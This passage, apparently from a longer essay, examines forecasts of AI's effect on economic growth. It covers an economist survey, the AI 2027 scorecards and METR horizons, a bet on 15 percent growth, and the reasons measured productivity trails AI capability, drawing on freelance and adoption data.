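The study's abstract gives "around 4%" as the experts' forecast under rapid progress, a rough figure for several groups combined. Economists expect less than that in both periods.

The forecasts for 2025–29 are a poor guide to the effects of rapid progress, because the period ends a year before AI has to reach the level in the scenario. If growth averages 2.4 percent from 2025 to 2027, it has to reach about 4.7 percent in 2028 and 2029 to average 3.3 percent over the five years. The forecasts for 2045–49 are more useful here, because by then AI would have been better than people at most tasks for about 15 years. Economists still expect growth of only 3.5 percent in that period. The typical economist's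 80 percent range runs from 1 to 7 percent, and the typical AI expert's from 2.3 to 9.3 percent.

The figures are low partly because economists expect people to adopt AI slowly even when it is very capable. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects people to use generative AI in 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050, compared with an estimate of about 3 percent for 2024. In the researchers' summary, economists also mention an aging population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. Some wrote that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The survey website displayed past growth figures prominently, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have kept forecasts too close to those figures.

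### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about what a given AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by fitting a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts, pooling the distributions and splitting the total variance into four parts. The results for growth in 2025–29 are as follows.

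| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, for a given level of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, for a given level of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from individual economists' own stated uncertainty, and only 16.4 percent comes from disagreement between economists. Nearly all of that disagreement, 16.1 of the 16.4 points, is about how much growth a given level of AI progress would bring. The split for 2045–49 is almost the same. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong about the main source of disagreement.

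The calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so it counts disagreement about which is more likely as disagreement about economics. Economists disagree widely about the chance of slow progress, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 17 to 60 percent. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are close, at 2.0 and 2.6 percent. Moving 43 percentage points of probability from one scenario to the other changes expected growth by only about 0.26 points, so combining them probably doesn't change the conclusion much.

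A more serious limit is that the 0.3 percent depends on what these economists think rapid progress would do to growth. The middle half of them gave rapid progress a chance of between 6.7 and 20 percent. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, that 13.3-point difference in probability changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. If it adds 15 points, as some AI company insiders expect, the same difference changes expected growth by 2 points. Disagreement about AI progress therefore matters little unless people expect large effects from it.

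Cunningham was comparing economists with AI insiders, but the survey included only 27 people from AI companies. The researchers also capped growth forecasts at 10 percent when calculating the variance, to limit the influence of extreme answers, although some AI experts had forecast far more. The survey is therefore good evidence about why economists disagree with one another, but weaker evidence about why they disagree with people who expect 30 percent growth.

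Economics still appears to be part of that larger dispute. For the same rapid scenario, AI experts forecast growth of 5.3 percent in 2045–49, while economists forecast 3.5 percent. Respondents may have imagined different AI under the same label, but their written explanations suggest that most departed from the description in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

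Debates between individuals show the same pattern. Clancy describes one with Tamay Besiroglu in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* Both assumed AI that can do every kind of human mental work. Besiroglu thought growth of 20 percent or more would then be pretty likely, and Clancy thought it pretty unlikely. They had agreed on what the AI could do, so they must have disagreed about what would happen next.

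### Why discussion has not changed forecasts

In a 2022 tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that also worked on the survey, tested whether hearing each other's arguments would bring the two sides' forecasts closer together. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that, on one question, the median AI expert gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 5 percent.

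Participants then read each other's reasoning, and the institute rewarded those who accurately predicted the other group's answers. By the end, the experts' estimate was still 25 percent, while the superforecasters' had fallen from 5 percent to 2.5 percent.

The institute then ran a more intensive exercise, called an adversarial collaboration, with 22 people on the risk of an AI catastrophe. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarize the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The exercise shows that disagreements about AI can be hard to resolve, but it did not test the arguments about economic growth.

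Asterisk offers a simple explanation, which is that both sides' arguments are weak. People form their expectations about how the world changes over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI, and a weak argument should not move them far. The usual rule for revising a probability is easiest to apply to odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if explosive growth is coming than if it isn't. A superforecaster at 5 percent has odds of 1 to 19, and an expert at 25 percent has odds of 1 to 3. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 would move the superforecaster to about 10 percent and the expert to 40, so they would still be far apart even if they agreed on how strong the argument was. A superforecaster at 2.5 percent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13 to reach 25 percent.

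Economic models rarely provide evidence that strong. Asterisk gives the example of Jones and Tonetti's model, which produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so readers can accept the model without changing their assumptions.

The explanation is partly circular, as Asterisk acknowledges, because if a strong argument means a persuasive one, unpersuasive arguments are weak by definition. The tournament's results would look the same if the arguments were strong and people were ignoring them. A better test is whether forecasters respond to new facts. In February 2026, members of another expert panel thought rapid AI progress was more likely than respondents to Karger and colleagues' survey had, but their economic forecasts were about the same. The panels had different members, so this is only a hint that people revise their views about AI more readily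 than their views about the economy.

### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasts of AI capability are easier to score than forecasts of growth because they usually have early deadlines and don't depend on adoption. In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published a detailed example, the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, AI takes over all coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at every kind of mental work, by the end of that year.

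*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which AI Futures Project assesses its own scenario, estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that pace, each year of the scenario takes about 1.5 years. The scenario places the events of 2027 between 1.7 and 2.7 years after its publication, so they would instead happen about 2.6 to 4.2 years after it. This matches the paper's range of late 2027 to mid-2029. AI Futures Project expects growth in computing and staff to slow, which would push the dates back further unless AI speeds up AI research.

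The grade depends on the method of averaging. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives 58 to 66 percent when averaging over categories of predictions, and a median of 84 percent for individual predictions. It describes the median as a worse guide. If the median is actually the better guide, the last events of the scenario would happen in mid-2028 instead of mid-2029.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside scorecard from April, counted 27 of the AI 2027 scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only 4 as behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. It also found that some of the scenario's risks had arrived before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them.

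Some of the scenario's error came from overestimating how much AI was already speeding up work in early 2025. The AI Futures Project made this mistake because METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The project now thinks the speedup it had assumed for early 2025 arrived late that year. Better measurements of existing AI would have improved this forecast even without a better theory of the future.

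A METR researcher made the opposite mistake. On January 14, 2026, the best model on METR's tasks had a time horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, a pace that would bring them to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. The researcher predicted 24 hours because growth had recently been faster. The forecast gave a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

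Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, but the model also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), the researcher called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

So far, the original forecast has done better than its author expected. The horizon of about 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is at the top of the January range and well below 100 hours. That estimate is rough, and newer models may have longer horizons. But if it is about right, the January median was too low, and the February correction, a roughly fourfold increase prompted by a single impressive model, was too high.

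We can also already check part of Karger and colleagues' scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can complete half of day-long freelance coding jobs. A model that finishes week-long software tasks half the time has probably passed that standard about four years early, though freelance jobs can be messier than METR's tasks. The slow scenario also includes robots that can unload dishwashers in some homes, so an economist who gave slow progress a high probability may have been wrong about software without being wrong overall.

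### How forecasts of economic effects have turned out

Forecasts about the economy are harder to score. The ten years in Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast start only once AI is in wide use, and McKinsey's forecast from the same year also depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology. If productivity stays flat, a defender of either forecast can say that adoption has been slower than assumed. To be testable, such a forecast would need to include the level of adoption at which its period begins and a way to measure that level.

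Goldman's investment forecast is easier to check. According to Cunningham's list of forecasts, its analysts expected US investment in AI to approach 1 percent of GDP by 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $448 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2025, or about 1.5 percent of US GDP. Some of that money went abroad or to things other than AI, but if at least two-thirds of it was US investment in AI, the country reached 1 percent five years early and Goldman's forecast was far too low. Firms hope to recover this spending, but it is not yet a gain in productivity.

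Someone scoring these forecasts could easily mistake recent US labor productivity growth for the start of an AI boom, because output per hour can also rise when firms work their existing staff and equipment harder. Labor productivity grew by about 2.5 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, but CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of TFP that removes this effect and grew by only 0.07 percent. The economists in the survey expected TFP to grow by 1.2 percent a year in 2025–29. They will have been too optimistic if the adjusted figure stays this low, though one year is too short to tell.

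The ten years covered by Acemoglu's forecast have already begun, so no one can postpone the test. But the extra 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year that he predicts is far too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. National data could therefore hardly confirm his forecast, though a surge in productivity could show that it was much too low.

Revenue figures for AI companies are available sooner than productivity data, and they show how much customers will pay for AI. An author of *AI 2027* wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the scenario's predictions, by a wider margin than when the authors graded them. Someone who checked only revenue would have thought the scenario too cautious, even though it predicted faster progress in capability than occurred.

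Revenue was lower than Aschenbrenner forecast, however. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) compares his prediction of about $100 billion a year with reported figures for spring 2026 of about $25 billion at OpenAI and $19 to 20 billion at Anthropic. The highest estimate it cites is about $60 billion. It lists his larger claims, an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 and a decisive advantage in the 2030s, as pending.

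Researchers may never be able to test some forecasts. The economists forecast 3.5 percent growth if AI progress is rapid, and they gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. If progress is moderate, nobody will learn whether they were right about how superhuman AI affects an economy. Researchers can score their overall forecast of 2.5 percent growth for 2025–29 in early 2030, however fast AI progresses.

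### A bet on 15 percent growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet made in August 2026 on whether US output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked a total of $60,000 that it will. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't.

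The bet measures growth from the highest level output per person had reached at least a year earlier, so that a recovery from a recession cannot decide it. If output per person fell by 14 percent and returned to its old level within a year, it would have grown by 16 percent from the bottom but by nothing from the peak. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The bet ends as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter, and later revisions do not reopen it.

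EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives different stakes in November, $80,000 from Moll against $20,000. It also lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's. The odds are still four to one, so more people may have joined on similar terms since August.

At those odds, the side betting on fast growth needs a 20 percent chance of winning to break even on average. MacAskill might put the chance at 30 percent and Moll at 3 percent, and both would consider the bet a good one, so neither need think the chance is 20 percent. Money may also be worth less to the winners if the country has suddenly become much richer, in which case MacAskill's side should require a higher chance before betting. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine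 and sides with Moll.

A win for MacAskill's side would be strong evidence against the view that bottlenecks will keep growth in single digits. It would not by itself prove that the growth would last or that AI caused it, since the terms require only the growth. A win for Moll's side would rule out much less, as some possible paths from the end of 2026 to the end of 2033 show.

| Growth in output per person | Size at the end of 2033 | Winner |
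|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.15 times | Moll's side |
| 4.5% a year | 1.36 times | Moll's side |
| 10% a year | 1.95 times | Moll's side |
| 14% a year | 2.50 times | Moll's side |
| 2% a year for six years, then 16% | 1.31 times | MacAskill's side |

Moll could therefore win the bet even if Moll and Imas were badly wrong that 4 to 5 percent is a reasonable baseline. A win for Moll would not show that AI had stopped improving, since both economists already expect an explosion in capabilities. Growth that took off in 2035 would come too late to count.

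One outcome would be stronger evidence than the other, even about the probability itself. Suppose one person gives 15 percent growth a 25 percent chance and another gives it a 5 percent chance. If it happens, the evidence favors the first person by five to one (25 to 5), but if it doesn't, the evidence favors the second by only about 1.3 to one (95 to 75).

Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet with a longer deadline. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if either world output or world energy use rises 30 percent above its previous yearly peak before 2043. Energy use could reveal a huge expansion that output statistics missed. The economist Bryan Caplan, who writes the blog, expects to lose an existing bet with Barnett about AI but offers to bet against him on explosive growth too.

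Less extreme forecasts will be easier and quicker to tell apart. EconoTimes reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects US growth to average 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession. After five years, growth of 3.5 percent would leave the economy about 5 percent larger than growth of 2.5 percent, the rate that surveyed economists expect for 2025–29. National statistics would show that gap years before the bet on 15 percent growth ends, though economists would still have to work out how much of it came from AI.

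## Why measured output lags behind measured capability

AI models can now prove famous mathematical conjectures and finish some software jobs that take a person a week, but US productivity is growing at about its average rate since the 1940s. Some forecasters think output will catch up once firms have had time to adapt. Others think people have overestimated how much AI saves them, in which case output may not catch up.

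### Many firms use AI, but most people use it little

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they recently used AI in any business function. The latest share answering yes is 25.0 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), up from 17.3 percent in November 2025 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Businesses are adopting AI faster than they planned, since their answers six months earlier had pointed to a share of about 22.7 percent.

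Older Census figures are much lower, partly because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that broadening the question raised the measured share from about 10 to about 18 percent. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a surge that comes mostly from the change in wording.

Other surveys report far more use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms actively use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) cites a Stanford figure of 78 percent for 2024. Part of the difference probably comes from firm size, because the Census figure counts every firm equally, however many people it employs. Among US firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7 percent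 used AI in October, compared with 23.3 percent of those with one to four (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

Most people in these firms still use AI only a little. Gallup found that 53 percent of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 percent used it daily (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant 2026) puts the share who use it at least weekly at 28 percent. The executives in the four-country survey averaged 1.5 hours of AI use a week.

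AI use this limited can produce only a small gain. Suppose the 28 percent of employees who use AI weekly do so for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, and work 1.35 times as fast during that time, the speed in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario. Each gains 0.35 × 1.5, or about half an hour a week, which is 1.3 percent of the 40-hour week. Across all employees, the gain is 0.28 × 1.3, or about 0.4 percent. That is the top of the range that Korinek and colleagues' formula gives for mid-2026, although the two calculations use different data.

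Few firms report effects that would contradict such a small number. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their employment. Two years earlier, when far fewer used AI, the figure was 94.6 percent.

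### What the productivity figures can detect

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that US output per hour grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In December, it raised the figure to 2.4 percent because new data showed that businesses had produced more than it first estimated (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). That 0.3-point revision is more than four times the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu expects from AI.

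Since late 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947. Recent growth looks strong mainly in comparison with the 2010s, when, as Syverson (2026) notes in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, the pace was only about half that of 1995 to 2004. Syverson also thinks the large swing in measured productivity during the pandemic came mostly from changes in which businesses and workers were active.

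If output per hour had kept growing at its old pace of 1.5 percent a year, it would now be about 5 percent lower. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point since 2019, roughly a tenth of the difference. The article also quotes Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, who calculates that total factor productivity has been falling in 2026 and sees no AI miracle.

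Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, see only a small effect on productivity so far. They describe the effects on jobs as small and mixed too, with some signs of harm to people early in their careers. They finished most of their analysis in June. Alex Imas is more optimistic. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, Imas changed an earlier assessment and wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the national figures were showing signs of gains from AI.

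Industry data are more informative, because industries differ in how much they use AI. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that productivity has grown faster in industries that adopted more AI, but that adoption explains little of the national pickup in growth. A small set of industries accounts for most of the gains. AI may have caused the faster growth, or productive industries may be quicker to try new tools. The evidence is about equally consistent with a national effect of half a percent and no effect at all.

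### Data centers raise GDP before anyone saves time

AI can also raise GDP without making any of its users more productive. When a company builds a data center, that year's GDP includes the spending on construction and equipment, minus anything imported. If the company spends $100, including $60 on imported chips, GDP rises by $40 that year even if nobody ever uses the building. If it spends the same amount in the same way the next year, it again adds $40 to the level of GDP but nothing to growth.

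Goldman Sachs estimates that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, according to Lichtenberg. That is 2.1 percent of GDP. Even if imports cancel three-quarters of it, the remainder, about 0.5 percent of GDP, is more than the formula's estimate of everything AI has added to TFP, so building AI has probably raised GDP more than using it has so far.

The job figures don't measure how much work AI does either. Goldman counts 319,000 more construction jobs tied to data centers than the trend since 2022 would have produced, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished. It also counts 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI, which leaves out firms that quietly stopped hiring.

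A building boom can also raise output per hour, so economists who want to know what AI use contributes should look at total factor productivity (TFP), or at productivity in industries that buy AI services instead of selling them. Carollo and colleagues report that the boom has also raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to add to overall inflation.

### Work that still needs checking

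One reason people get little from a capable model may be that its work falls slightly short of what they need. On some Epoch AI tasks, for example, the best models met 65 percent of the requirements but finished none of the tasks. Such work can still help, but someone has to check it, which limits the benefit.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Giving it to AI takes 5 minutes, checking the result takes 20, and if the result is bad, the person does the whole task again by hand. If the AI's work is good with probability *p*, the average time is:

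time with checking = 5 + 20 + 60 × (1 − *p*)

Without the check, the time is 5 minutes plus the average cost of the errors that slip through. If each one costs *L* minutes to put right later, that is:

time without checking = 5 + *L* × (1 − *p*)

These numbers are invented, but they show why reliability matters so much.

| Chance that AI's work is good | Time with checking | Time saved | Skipping the check pays if an error costs less than |
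|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 minutes | 8% | 1.7 hours |
| 80% | 37 minutes | 38% | 2.7 hours |
| 95% | 28 minutes | 53% | 7.7 hours |
| 99% | 25.6 minutes | 57% | 34 hours |

Even a perfect model cuts the time a task takes by at most 58 percent while a person keeps checking its work, and by 92 percent once they stop. Raising reliability from 95 to 99 percent therefore saves little time on checked work, but it lets the firm stop checking work in which an error would waste up to 34 hours, rather than up to 7.7. If the need for checking is the main obstacle, productivity could rise suddenly after years of small gains.

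*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats checking AI's work as the main limit on growth. In its model, the cost of producing work with AI falls quickly, but the cost of checking that work falls slowly because checking takes human time. Catalini, Hui and Wu point out that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. Gallup's findings also fit this model. Frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in mental effort, as Kemp notes.

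This account does not easily explain the lag in work that AI already does well. A firm can check a translated email or a basic chart almost at once, but nearly half of US employees never use AI or use it less than a few times a year. Furman argues that firms would still have large gains to make even if models stopped improving today, because firms use only a fraction of what current models can do.

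Catalini and colleagues also warn that competition may push firms to stop checking AI's work too early, which would raise their reported output while hidden errors accumulated. A jump in productivity after checking stopped would therefore be weak evidence of a real gain until the effects of those errors appeared. Using a second AI to check the work may not help if both models make the same mistakes.

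### Slow adoption and the productivity J-curve

Another explanation is that firms need years to reorganize around a new technology. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, several years later. Fortune (2026) reports that commentators now apply Solow's line to AI.

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1899. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected every machine to it. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft, so they gained little. The large gains came after they gave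 each machine its own motor and arranged the building around the flow of work.

An insurer might now make the same mistake with AI. If a model drafts a decision on a claim in a minute but the file still waits three days for a manager's signature, the customer sees no difference. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate Banking Committee that gains on single tasks do not automatically raise a firm's productivity and that complementary investments matter enormously.

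In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably spread over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish better AI methods from useful products built with them, and both from adoption by people and organizations. Methods can improve within months, but institutions change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The share of health care businesses using AI rose from 18.1 to 27.6 percent in less than a year, according to Kent Applied. This rise is only weak evidence against their argument, because the figure includes clinics that use AI to write letters but not in treatment.

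Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained such delays more exactly in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a major technology first spend money and working time on new processes, training and data. Official statistics mostly leave out this investment, so measured productivity falls at first and rises later, in a J-shaped curve.

Here is how it works in an invented firm with 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit a year:

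1. In year 1, the firm moves 10 workers from production to redesigning its processes. It now makes 90 units with 100 workers, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent.
2. In year 2, the first changes make the remaining 90 production workers 5 percent more productive.
3. In year 3, five of the redesigners return to production, and everyone there is 10 percent more productive than at the start.
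4. In year 4, all 100 workers are back in production, and each makes 20 percent more than at the start.

The last column of the table adds one unit for each worker who was redesigning processes, as statisticians would if they counted that work as investment.

| Year | Production workers | Units per production worker | Measured output | Output with redesign work included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
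| 1 | 90 | 1.00 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 1.05 | 94.5 | 104.5 |
| 3 | 95 | 1.10 | 104.5 | 109.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.20 | 120 | 120 |

Measured output falls below its starting level for two years, then rises 33 percent from its low point. If the redesign work is included, output never falls, and it rises by only 20 percent. The official figures therefore understate growth early on and overstate it later.

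Firms start using AI at different times, so gains at some can cancel out losses at others. Furman divides firms into about 10 percent that have learned to use AI and gained a lot, a group whose productivity has fallen while they experiment, and a majority that have hardly begun. If productivity rose 20 percent in the first group and fell 10 percent in a second group twice as large, the average change would be zero.

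There is evidence that such unmeasured investment can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting investments linked to computer hardware and software would have put US total factor productivity 15.9 percent above the official figure by 2017. But that estimate reflects decades of computer use, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

The dip in output while firms reorganize probably explains little of the present gap. If many firms were in that dip, executives should report lower productivity, but nine in ten report no effect. Most firms seem not to have started reorganizing, so the delay comes mainly from low use of AI.

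The historical comparison has limits too. Wells notes that businesses have adopted AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet at comparable stages, so the lag could be much shorter than electricity's. The comparison also covers only technologies that eventually succeeded, so people who use it to predict AI's future are assuming that AI will succeed too.

### Benefits that GDP leaves out

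AI could also be producing benefits that GDP does not record. Suppose a family pays a freelancer $100 to translate some documents. If it uses a free chatbot the next time, the family still gets its translation, but GDP is $100 lower until the family spends the money on something else and the freelancer finds other work.

Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that US consumers had gained about $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. They based this on how much people said they would want to be paid to give it up for a month. The estimate is uncertain because nobody actually had to give up the service, but it shows that the benefits missing from GDP could be as large as the gains economists have found in production.

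Price statistics may hide other gains. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen and that this may partly reflect new AI features. If a product costs 10 percent more and is 10 percent more useful, its real price has not changed. If statisticians record the whole increase as inflation, they will understate real output.

Benefits that GDP leaves out cannot explain why executives see so little effect in their own firms, since a firm would notice its own savings even if GDP did not include them. These benefits also don't excuse a wrong forecast of GDP. If someone predicted 10 percent growth and the economy grew 3 percent while households got a great deal of free help from AI, the forecast was still wrong, though AI may have made people better off than the statistics suggest.

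### Overstatement and the interests of forecasters

Lastly, people may overestimate how much useful work AI does. Developers in METR's first trial, for example, misjudged their own gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that their firms' measured gains were smaller than the gains the executives perceived. The executives still reported positive effects, which seemed to come mostly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs.

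Many forecasters also have a financial interest in high expectations. AI companies need investors to pay for data centers, banks earn fees from arranging the money, and consultancies sell advice on adoption. These interests give forecasters a reason to publish hopeful results first, though they do not make a forecast wrong. McKinsey's finding that profit effects have not spread is more credible because it is awkward for a firm that sells AI projects, although a consultancy can also win business by telling clients they have fallen behind.

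Companies can also have reasons to blame job cuts on AI. Mihov thinks some technology firms use AI as an excuse for having hired too many people during the pandemic. Lichtenberg reports that the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Models improved over those five months, so the count must depend on much more than what AI can do.

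Overstatement does not explain the best capability results well. A proof checker rejects false proofs whatever a company claims, and independent groups run several of the tests of AI on paid work. Overstatement more plausibly explains inflated estimates of savings, which often depend on users' impressions or a model's guesses.

### What freelance markets reveal

Freelance work can help separate some of these explanations, because clients can switch to AI without reorganizing anything, just by no longer posting jobs. If slow reorganization were the only obstacle, demand for freelancers should already have fallen wherever AI does acceptable work.

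In November 2026, *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that clients were combining skills in new ways. AI-related projects also had larger budgets and involved more hours. The study uses the two companies' own data, and both benefit from the conclusion that AI changes freelance work instead of eliminating it.

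Counts from outside Upwork are less favorable. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32 percent in writing, 27 percent in IT and networking, and 20 percent in translation. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less.

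In the first half of 2026, total postings fell by another 19.1 percent and entry-level postings by 29.3 percent. Entry-level jobs were less than 9 percent of postings in 2025, so they can account for at most about 14 percent of the total fall. AI may also be replacing more advanced work, or clients may be posting less for other reasons, such as a weak economy or a move to competing sites. The counts alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

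Spending on AI work grew at the same time. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent over the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13 percent. Total income therefore rose by about 65 percent (1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65). This does not necessarily conflict with the larger budgets in OpenAI's study, which covered AI-related projects in many kinds of work.

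The fall in small contracts suggests that AI is already good enough for some simple jobs when clients can adopt it immediately, which is evidence against a strong version of the overstatement explanation. But Fable 5 completed only 15.8 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, most of which came from Upwork freelancers, so the quality of AI's work still seems to limit what clients can give it on larger jobs.

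### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations for late 2028 through 2030. If the main obstacle is quality, gains should follow soon after better models, and firms should delegate more work without checking it. If the main obstacle is reorganization, firms that have redesigned their processes should pull well ahead of similar firms with the same models, even if those models are old.

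In that case, the effect on an industry should be large enough to see. If a third of an industry's firms reorganize over four years and each becomes 20 percent more productive, the industry's productivity rises by 6.7 percent, or about 1.6 points a year more than it otherwise would. Computing and publishing, where more than 60 percent of firms use AI, would be good places to look, though growth in companies that sell AI should be measured separately.

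Revenue is informative because customers will not keep paying for AI that never saves them money. At first they may buy it in the hope of saving money later, so revenue can grow before savings do. Companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026. If the equipment they buy lasts five years and investors want a 10 percent return, it has to bring in about $260 billion a year after the cost of power and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $45 billion a year in spring 2026. Some of the equipment serves other businesses, such as search, advertising and ordinary cloud computing, but customers will still have to save far more with AI than they have so far to justify spending on this scale.

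| Observation | If work is just below standard | If reorganization is slow | If GDP misses the benefits | If gains are overstated | Current reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity in early-adopting industries | Jumps soon after better models arrive | Pulls ahead gradually | Rises little, while customers get more | Shows no lasting lead | Somewhat faster growth, which explains little of the national pickup (Cakir Melek and Miller) |
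| Unchecked delegation | Rises sharply as errors become rare | Rises slowly even where models are reliable | Rises mostly among consumers | Stays limited to cheap, simple work | Small freelance contracts have declined (Huxiu); no good data inside firms |
| Gains at reorganized firms | Small until models improve | Much larger than at similar firms | Better products but little extra revenue | Small, or disappear when measured carefully | Large gains at perhaps 10% of firms (冯) |
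| Use of older models | Falls quickly, since users need the best | Stays common and still brings growing gains | No clear prediction | Stays common because newer ones add little | Under 6% of businesses in one dataset use platforms for open models, but their share is rising (Carollo and colleagues) |
| AI revenue and customers' savings | Both jump with better models | Revenue rises first, then savings overtake it | Savings at home far exceed revenue | Revenue stalls because savings fall short | About $45 billion of revenue at two companies in spring; no direct measure of savings |

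Open models, which anyone can download, are only a rough proxy for older models. They are not always old, though they usually trail the best closed models by some months. A better measure would be how much of AI companies' traffic goes to models more than a year old, and what customers achieve with them.

### When a delay stops being a good defense

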